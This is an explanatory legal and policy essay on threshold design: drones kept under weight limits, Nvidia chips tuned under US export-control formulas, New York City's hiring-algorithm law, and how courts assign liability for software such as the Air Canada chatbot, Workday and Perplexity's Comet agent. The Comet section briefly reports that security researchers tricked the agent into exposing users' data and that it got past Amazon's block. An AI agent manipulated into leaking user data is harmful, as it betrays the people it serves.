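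Before the Harmonized System gained a heading for unmanned aircraft (8806) in January 2022, customs authorities commonly classified drones with built-in cameras as cameras. Under a note to the chapter, the new heading covers drones with built-in cameras but excludes flying toys meant solely for amusement, which fall under the toy heading. The heading is divided by weight, and its lowest band ends at 250 g.

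That figure came from a 2015 task force advising the FAA, which estimated that a 250 g object falling at about 25 meters per second carries roughly 80 joules, enough for a 30% chance of killing a person it hits on the head. That December, the FAA began to require registration of drones heavier than 250 g.

In October 2019 the Chinese company DJI released the Mavic Mini, which weighed 249 g. Japan's aviation law covered drones weighing 200 g or more, so DJI sold a 199 g version there with a smaller battery, which cut the maximum flight time from 30 minutes to 18. In June 2022 Japan lowered its limit to 100 g, so the law now covered the 199 g version too, which still had the shorter flight time.

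A drone designed to stay under the American limit can exceed it once the owner adds propeller guards, because the limit applies to the total weight at takeoff, including attachments. DJI also sells a larger battery for a later model, the Mini 3 Pro, that takes the drone over 250 g.

### Slower links: the A800 and H800

American export rules for AI chips rely on more complicated numbers. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that could help its armed forces develop AI. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a license if it met two conditions:

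1. **Link speed:** it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding both directions together.
2. **Processing:** its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits, came to 4,800 or more.

A chip could reach the second figure with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. According to the company's data sheet, it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its processing score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, only 4% above the threshold. Its link ran at exactly 600 GB/s. About a month after the rule, news appeared of the A800, Nvidia's replacement for China. It had the same processing score but a link of 400 GB/s, so it fell outside the rule, which covered only chips that met both conditions.

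The H800 followed in March 2023. It was a version of the newer H100 with its link speed cut from 900 GB/s to 400. Its processing score was about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but it still needed no license.

Link speed had seemed a reasonable measure because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Slower links leave the chips idle for longer, but engineers can arrange the work to reduce that idle time. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. By then the bureau had concluded that chips not covered by the 2022 rule could train AI models nearly as well as those it covered.

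### Performance density: the H20 and RTX 4090D

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), released that October, replaced the test. As the National Law Review explained, link speed no longer counted. (The bureau's reply to one commenter states that it kept the link-speed measure, but the final text of the main chip category contains none.)

The processing score became "total processing performance", or TPP:

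TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bit length

The 2 is there because manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. The calculation therefore gives much the same result as the old one. The new element was performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. For chips designed or marketed for data centers, the two numbers combined as follows:

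| TPP | Performance density | Export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, normally refused |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | License, normally refused |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to the bureau |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to the bureau |
| Any other combination | | Not covered |

The bureau added density to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into the equivalent of a restricted one. If a maker cuts a chip in half, each half has half the TPP but the same density. If an H100, with a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimeters, were divided into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,979 and a density of 19.4, and would still need a license. If it were divided into ten, each would have a TPP of 1,583 and would not need one, although linking the chips would be expensive.

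Nvidia's main answer was the H20, which uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with much of its processing power disabled. The data sheet gives 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The calculation is:

- TPP: 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 limit, or 1.3%.
- Performance density: 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91, which is 0.29 below the 3.2 limit, or 9%.

The H20 thus avoided even the duty to give notice. That duty would have applied if the chip had 2% more processing power, or if Nvidia had achieved the same performance on a chip of 740 square millimeters or less. A limit on density therefore favors a large chip with idle parts over a compact, efficient one.

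Nvidia gave up most of the quality that the rule measured, but kept the H20's 900 GB/s link and its fast memory, which the rule did not measure. The H20 could move about 4,000 GB/s to and from memory, more than the standard H100. Memory speed matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users, because the processor often waits for data.

Nvidia made the RTX 4090D for gamers. The rule covered chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers only if their TPP was 4,800 or more. The ordinary RTX 4090 scored about 5,285. Nvidia cut 11% of the processing cores, which brought the 4090D to about 4,707, or 1.9% under the limit. The rule also depended partly on how the seller described the chip. The 4090D's density was about 7.7, so it would have needed a license if Nvidia had marketed it for data centers.

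### A license for one product

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to the company's filing that month (Nvidia, 2025). Officials were now regulating qualities that the 2023 formula had left out, and they used the H20 itself to set the threshold.

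Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, about as much as the $4.6 billion of H20 chips it sold that quarter. In the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress described the H20 as designed specifically for the Chinese market, so the company had no obvious place to send the surplus.

The administration reversed course after three months (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Nvidia reported in an August filing that officials expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, though they had published no regulation requiring this. Fortune (2025) reported that the company left the H20 out of its forecast for the next quarter but estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. Nvidia also asked to sell China a modified version of its newer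 Blackwell chip.

### Licensed sales in 2026

In January 2026 the US government eased its policy on exporting much stronger chips to China. Exporters still need a license, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

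The bureau named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By their makers' specifications, the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, and the MI325X has one of about 20,900, which is less than half a percent under the limit. In this case, officials seem to have set the limit to fit existing chips. Nvidia could now seek permission to sell China the H200, which has almost seven times the TPP of the chip Nvidia had designed to need no permission.

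The January rule also makes it much less attractive to design a version of a chip specially for China. Its summary limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The detailed conditions do not repeat this limit, but they cap the total processing performance of a chip's exports to China at 50% of the total shipped to American customers of the same chip. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would therefore have an export allowance of zero.

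An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before export. The earlier rules took a chip's performance to be the highest figure in the maker's manual or brochure, so they relied more on what the maker said about its product.

Permission did not lead to many sales at first. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was also restricting purchases. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licenses in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). The United States was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

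A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country instead of importing them. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule meant to stop such remote arrangements from circumventing the export limits (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule requires a license to supply covered chips for a data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, the equivalent of about 758 H200s.

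Operators could stay under a limit on total computing power by dividing their equipment between sites. Two sites with 700 H200s each would have about 11.1 million TPP per site, below the limit. The rule therefore adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), published the day the rule took effect, advised operators to check whether their sites might count as one and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. Separate sites apparently still count separately, so future disputes may be about what counts as a link.

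The same rule formally withdrew most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing system that the government had declined to enforce since May 2025.

### Months to redesign, a year or more to respond

News of the A800 came a month after the first rule, and the bureau took about a year to close the gap. The RTX 4090D appeared ten weeks after the second rule. By February 2024, four months after that rule, Nvidia was giving Chinese customers samples of its new data-center chips, but the H20 did not need a license until April 2025. Japan's lower drone limit took effect two years and eight months after DJI's 199 g model came out.

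These intervals make chip design look faster than it is. Nvidia was mostly disabling parts of chips it already made, which is quick, and the government had warned it by letter in August 2022 that the A100 and H100 would need licenses. A limit that forced a company to design a new chip would presumably give officials more time.

The bureau was slow even though it can issue such rules without first publishing a proposal. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to get under the limit and enable Chinese AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The H20 control came 16 months later. The bureau's rule on remote access came 37 months after October 2023, when it described Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers and asked for comments on it.

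A company can profit from a design that it expects officials to ban. Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip in one quarter roughly equaled its loss on leftover stock and commitments. But the rules did reduce its business in China. Fortune (2024) reported that China's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue had fallen from as much as a quarter to a mid-single-digit percentage.

### Compliance or evasion?

The defense of these products rests on the same principle as Bradley's sugar ruling and tariff engineering, that a product is lawful if it honestly passes the lawmakers' test. The bureau told a commenter in 2023 that companies design compliance programs "to follow the rules as they are written". It also described its controls as focused and said they would not impair civilian trade. On that account, the government chose to allow sales below the limit. If officials could punish a company for coming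 too close, nobody would know where the limit was.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls encourage Chinese competitors and shut American companies out of the market, according to Fortune (2025). If he is right, the limits are bad policy, but a chip just below a limit may still go against the policy's purpose.

Critics answer that the controls were meant to slow China's military use of AI, and that a chip built for Chinese AI developers defeats that purpose whatever its score. This criticism fits the H800 well, because the chip kept the H100's processing power and DeepSeek trained a leading model on it. It fits the H20 less well, because that chip had about 15% of the H100's TPP and so gave up much of its training performance. The objection to the H20 rests on how well it runs finished models.

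Drones are easier to defend. DJI's earlier Spark weighed 300 g, and at the same speed a 249 g drone hits with 17% less energy. The redesign delivered some of the safety that the limit was meant to encourage, because weight is closely related to the harm. Link speed was only loosely related to a chip's value for training, so Nvidia could reduce it without giving up much of what worried the government. (Thresholds for training compute depend on a similar relationship.)

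Lowering a limit to catch such designs also covers products that nobody meant to restrict. In 2023 the bureau excluded most consumer chips so that its thresholds would not cover more of them as they improved, but the RTX 4090, a gaming card, was already 10% over the limit.

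## New York City's hiring-algorithm law and whom it covers

Whether New York City's law on hiring software applies depends on how heavily an employer relies on the software's score. Usually only the employer knows this, so outsiders can't check it the way they can weigh a drone or test a chip. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, and few employers have said that it applies to them.

### What the law requires

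New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them what the tool assesses. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

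The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool every day for a year could cost $546,500 ($500 + 364 × $1,500), plus fines for missing notices.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

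If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Under a common rule of thumb in federal discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with any ratio as long as the employer posts the result.

The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), issued by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, includes an example in which a tool selects 215 of 412 white men (52.2%) and 7 of 17 Native American women (41.2%). The women's selection rate is 0.789 times the men's, the only ratio below 0.8 in the example. An auditor could leave this ratio out because the rule allows that for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary would still have to show how many of these women applied and their selection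 rate.

### From "substantially assist" to three conditions

The statute covers software that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, "used to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In ordinary English, a score that a recruiter consults for every applicant might well assist her substantially. The department's final rule is narrower. It covers an employer only if the employer does at least one of these things:

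1. relies solely on the output and considers nothing else;
2. uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
3. uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

The first condition adds little to the word "replace". The second narrows "substantially" to "more than anything else", although a score can matter a great deal without mattering most. The third applies only when the score overrules a person's conclusion. The department's first draft, in September 2022, also covered using a score to "modify" such a conclusion. That wording would more easily have covered a recruiter who lowers her own rating after seeing a poor score. The department dropped that word in December, saying it had changed the definition "to ensure greater focus".

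The technical half of the definition, by contrast, became broader. The final rule removed the December draft's condition about cross-validation, a method of testing a model on data held back from its training. One commenter in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) asked the city to remove "statistical modeling" and "data analytics", but both terms stayed. Even a fairly simple statistical model can therefore count. An employer that wants to avoid the law has more room to argue about what its recruiters do than about whether its software meets the technical definition.

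The rule also limits the law's scope by defining a "candidate" as someone who has applied for a specific position. This excludes software that searches for people to invite to apply. The law covers early screening of applicants, even if people make the final choice.

### One score, three uses

Suppose a hotel company buys a tool that scores each applicant from 0 to 100. It could use the score in three ways to decide whom to interview for a front-desk job:

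| Use | Method | Under the city's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | The software rejects everyone who scores below 70 | Covered by condition 1 |
| B | The score counts for 40%, a recruiter's rating for 30% and a typing test for 30% | Covered by condition 2 |
| C | The score, the rating and the test count for a third each | Not covered |

The law does not cover use C because the score has no more weight than either of the other two criteria. The software and any bias in it are the same in all three cases.

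Scores with equal weights can still differ in how much they influence a ranking. Suppose an employer averages the recruiter's rating, the test result and the tool's score. The ratings and test results all fall between 60 and 70, while the tool's scores run from 20 to 95. Together, the rating and the test can put one applicant ahead of another by at most (10 + 10) ÷ 3, or about 6.7 points. An applicant who leads by more than 20 points on the tool's score will therefore always rank higher, regardless of the other two scores. The rule leaves unclear whether "weighted" refers to the percentages in the formula or to each score's actual effect on the ranking.

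The company could switch from B to C in an afternoon and interview nearly the same people. That would be a redesign to the line, because the formula would change. If the company only told recruiters to "consider the whole application" while they kept following the score, that would be relabeling. An applicant could not tell whether the company had redesigned the process or relabeled it.

### A search of 391 employers

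In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) looked for the audits and notices that the law requires. They started with employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added leading internship providers and employers from a pilot search, and removed those with no presence near New York. They then drew a random sample of 391 from the remaining 511.

In October and November 2023, 155 students searched these employers' websites, and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, as if they were looking for a job. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the study had missed anything.

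| Employers | Number | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Of the 26 that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

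The sample probably overstates how common audits were. The researchers' list included employers from the pilot search, which had already found 14 with posted audits. If all 14 stayed on the list, a random draw of 391 from 511 would include about 11 of them. The students may have undercounted notices, because they did not submit applications and so could not see those that employers emailed to applicants.

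Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know whether the roughly 95% of these employers with nothing on their websites broke the law. Such an employer might not use a hiring tool of this kind, or might never have heard of the law. It might have decided that its use falls outside the definition, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have an audit that it prefers to keep private. It might also have complied by emailing the notices or posting the documents where the students did not find them.

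Some of these employers are breaking the law and others are not, but outsiders cannot tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had posted an audit but could not calculate a compliance rate, because they did not know how many employers the law covered.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted, only nine were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would produce ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

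### The comptroller's audit

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had received two complaints in two years. The comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's 311 line. Only three went to the right place, and one caller was told to complain to the employer, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

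The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, all 32 came from published lists of companies that had posted audits. Reviewing them could reveal badly done audits but would miss any employer that wrongly decided it did not need one.

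The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Investigators will interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools, which could show how recruiters use the scores in practice. The department would not research why it received so few complaints or set up a process to look for violations that no one had complained about.

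Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the comptroller concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. The comptroller's reading seems better, because the statute lets the city's lawyers go to court over a violation and does not require a complaint first.

Enforcement may now become stricter. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in the fall Levine set out an AI strategy based largely on enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires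 a study of how such tools affect employees.

The definition seems likely to stay the same for now. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned changes to the chapter that contains the hiring rules, but they concern matters such as hidden fees, subscriptions and funeral prices.

### Why so few employers come forward

Some employers do not use these tools, including the one that kept them out of its New York hiring. But large employers have strong reasons to automate. NYU Langone Health told the department that in one year it received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions, about 29 for each, and needed data analytics to process them. Data analytics can mean a filter that removes nurses without a license, though, and such a filter would probably fall outside the law because it makes no prediction.

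Ignorance of the law is a more likely explanation for small firms than for the employers in the Cornell sample, many of which were big enough to have lawyers. But some employers may have misunderstood the law. Some websites stated that the company did not rely "solely" on automated tools, apparently to show that the law did not apply, but that rules out only the first of the three conditions.

There are also signs of relabeling. One employer posted an audit behind a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered. The 23 employers who said the law did not apply to them may have overstated their recruiters' role, or they may have been right. Only 7% of the sample replied, and nobody checked the answers.

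Weak enforcement makes it cheaper for employers to decide that the law doesn't cover them. If an employer has a 1% chance of paying a full year's fines, the expected cost is about $5,500, which may well be less than the cost of an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says employers have "unfettered" discretion over whether they are covered. That discretion is limited in law, because the city can reject an employer's reading and fine it, but the department received two complaints in two years and so had little occasion to do this.

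Posting a bad audit can cost far more than the fine, because rejected applicants could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. They might rely on disparate-impact law, which lets people challenge a hiring test that disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the Trump administration is attacking this part of civil rights law. Employers may therefore have less to fear from federal agencies than they did in 2023, but applicants can still sue. (In *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant sued the software's vendor.)

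The law's narrow definition probably explains more of employers' silence than dishonesty does. An employer can keep using a tool's score, give it a third of the weight in its decisions and truthfully say that the tool needs no audit. The best evidence of the tool's influence would be records of how often recruiters depart from its ranking. If they interview the top-ranked applicants 98% of the time, the weights in the company's policy have little practical effect.

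Wright and colleagues would cover any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer says it uses the result. That would remove the difference between uses B and C. But employers would lose a reason to rely less on scores, as Wright and colleagues partly acknowledge, and they would have to audit even tools that their recruiters mostly ignore.

### Colorado and California choose other words

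Colorado's 2024 AI act used a broader phrase. It applied to AI that made an important decision, such as whom to hire, or was a "substantial factor" in making it. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could change the outcome. All three of the hotel company's uses would have met that test.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, and technology companies and other businesses lobbied to change it. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The new law, which applies from January 2027, covers technology that "materially influences" a decision. A score that counts for a third of the decision plausibly does that, but employers can argue about "materially" much as they have about "substantially".

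California narrowed its wording more sharply. In November 2024 the state's privacy agency proposed to cover technology that replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it, meaning that a person used the output as a key factor. Business groups objected to the cost, and in April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to limit the rules. The final version, approved that September, covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business decides without human involvement.

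The California agency did define human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyze it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves a list without reading it does not count. (The EU's high-risk filter also depends partly on human review.)

| Law | A: automatic cutoff | B: score counts for 40% | C: score counts for a third |
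|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, final rule | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| California privacy rules, 2024 draft | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| California privacy rules, final | Covered | Not covered if a qualified person reviews | Not covered if a qualified person reviews |

California's test is harder to satisfy by changing percentages, because it depends on what the reviewer knows and does. But an inspector would still need to watch the reviewer work, because a company could train its recruiters and give them full authority on paper while leaving them ten seconds for each applicant.

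California employers face a second definition under the state's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025. These cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates" a human one, which includes all three uses. They do not require an audit, but they make employers keep records for four years and allow a court to consider whether an employer tested for bias. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) calls the result an increasingly complex set of obligations. An employer that adds a qualified reviewer can avoid the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions but is still just as exposed to a discrimination claim.

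## Software as agent, tool or user: Workday, Air Canada and Amazon v. Perplexity

Whether New York's hiring law applies depends on how much an employer relies on software. Other disputes are about who is legally responsible for what software does. Nobody can sue a program, so a court has to attribute its actions to the company that made it, the company that deployed it or the customer who gave it instructions. The parties argue over this by calling the software an agent, a tool or part of the user's browser.

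### A program in agency law

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes American case law in volumes that courts often follow. Under its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent must act under the control of the principal, the person the agent represents. According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program can be neither agent nor principal. Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and the user of a program that malfunctions is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

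American law on electronic transactions nevertheless uses the term "electronic agent". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, uses it for a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each action. The drafters had a narrow aim, which was to prevent a company from arguing that it had no contract because it never agreed to an order its computer accepted overnight. Under the act, programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it. The official comments call such a program a tool of the person who uses it. Congress passed a similar rule in 2000, which applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person who will be bound.

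The two texts use the word differently, but the same person is usually responsible under both. Suppose a hotel's booking program sells a $300 room for $30. If a clerk had done this, the hotel could argue that she had exceeded her authority and that the guest should have known. A program has no authority to exceed, so the hotel would have to rely on something else, such as the law on obvious mistakes.

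The model act also lets individuals undo some of their own errors if the program they were dealing with offered no way to correct them. That rule may not help a guest whose AI assistant books ten rooms instead of one, because the assistant made the error.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the answer linked to a page saying the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

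In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. He took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The much-quoted words about a separate entity are his summary of the airline's position.

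Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the answer accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline pointed to the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

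Calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped Air Canada, because a company is ordinarily liable for what its agents tell customers in the course of their work. To avoid liability, the airline needed the chatbot to be an independent person, which would have left Moffatt with a claim against something with no money. The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked. But California has enacted a similar rule, which took effect in January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still dispute causation or foreseeability.

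### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Federal discrimination law covers employers, their agents and employment agencies, so he had to argue that Workday, a software vendor, was one of these.

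The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show that Workday was an employment agency. He then added two theories, that Workday was an "indirect employer" or an employer's "agent", according to Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. Workday answered that it was not an employment agency because it did not "procure" applicants, and that it was not an agent because it did not perform a traditional function of employers. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission filed a brief against the company, arguing that its screening and referral made it an employment agency.

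In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Lin again rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. Such agencies find workers for employers or jobs for workers, whereas Mobley had described software that screened people who had already applied. But she accepted that Workday could be an agent of employers, because they had allegedly delegated to it their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage". Mobley had received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application.

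Lin distinguished this from software that applies an employer's criteria by rote. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin also reasoned that treating software decisions differently from human ones could gut discrimination law, since employers could hand over their screening and leave applicants with nobody to sue.

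The possible agent in this case is Workday, the company. Lin did not hold that a program can be an agent, so her order is compatible with the Restatement's comment. It is harder to reconcile with the requirement that the principal control the agent, because many employers cannot see how a vendor's software ranks people. But an employer can still tell the vendor what to do or switch the tool off, and agency law has never required the principal to understand the agent's methods.

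Vendors now have a reason to say that their customers make the decisions. A vendor could make this true by redesigning its software to fit the legal distinction, so that each employer writes the criteria and sets the cutoff. It could also leave the software alone and change the contract to say that customers decide. An employer that tells New York officials its recruiters barely use the score is in effect supporting the vendor's claim. The two kinds of software are also hard to separate, because a typical ranking tool applies criteria that the employer chose but sets the weight of each one itself.

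In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective action under the federal age discrimination law. It covered people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and been denied employment recommendations. Workday told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July Lin extended the collective to applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought. People have to opt in to a collective action, and preliminary certification mainly allows lawyers to notify them. Neither the 2024 order nor the certification decided whether Workday was in fact an agent or whether its tools discriminated.

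### An assistant goes shopping

Perplexity, an AI company, released its Comet browser in July 2025. Comet works like Google Chrome but has an optional AI "agent", the Assistant, that can carry out tasks on websites. Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon asks it to buy batteries. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The browser on the user's computer then loads the next page from Amazon.

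Perplexity's first shopping product, "Buy with Pro", placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected in November 2024, and Perplexity agreed to stop. Amazon's lawyer maintained in a letter to Perplexity, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), that the company had also agreed not to use AI agents in Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms.

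The dispute over Comet concerned the user-agent string, a short piece of text that a browser sends to a website to identify itself. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026), Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example through this string, and confine them to the public parts of the site. Comet sent the same string as Chrome, so Amazon could not readily tell the Assistant from a person. Amazon blocked Comet on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past the block. The parties still dispute whether Perplexity changed the string on purpose.

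Amazon sued that November. Its complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Perplexity's chief business officer had told Amazon in August that Comet was not "agentic", although the company marketed it that way. If the allegation is true, Perplexity called Comet agentic when promoting it to customers but denied this to Amazon, which wanted to keep agents off its site.

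Both companies had money at stake. Amazon earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025. Advertisers pay for people to see their ads, so Amazon has to filter out ad views by software before it bills them. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Perplexity answered in a blog post that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" than in easy shopping. Amazon also had its own shopping tools, including "Buy For Me". Its stated objections were that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that security researchers had tricked Comet into exposing users' data.

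### Who "accesses" the store?

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. The result therefore depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers, and the parties' arguments suggested three answers:

| Description of the Assistant | Who enters the store | What follows |
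|---|---|---|
| The user's tool | The user | Perplexity has not accessed Amazon's computers |
| Perplexity acting for the user | Perplexity, with the user's permission | Amazon's permission may be needed too |
| An outside bot | Perplexity | Amazon can refuse it or make it identify itself |

Perplexity argued for the first description. It said its computers never contacted Amazon's, because Amazon sent each page to the user's computer and only screenshots went on to Perplexity. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's website. Perplexity also said that any intent the Assistant had was the user's, because the Assistant was "mere computer software".

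Amazon replied that Safari waits for the user to click, while the Assistant navigates the store on its own. It quoted Perplexity as saying that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper", and argued that Perplexity was responsible for this autonomous behavior because its servers directed each step. Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which the court held Power Ventures liable. The company had kept sending messages through Facebook, with its users' consent, after Facebook told it to stop.

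Amazon's emphasis on autonomy supports its case less than it seems to, because an autonomous program could be acting for either the user who set the goal or the company that runs it. The better evidence for Amazon was that Perplexity's servers determined what to click.

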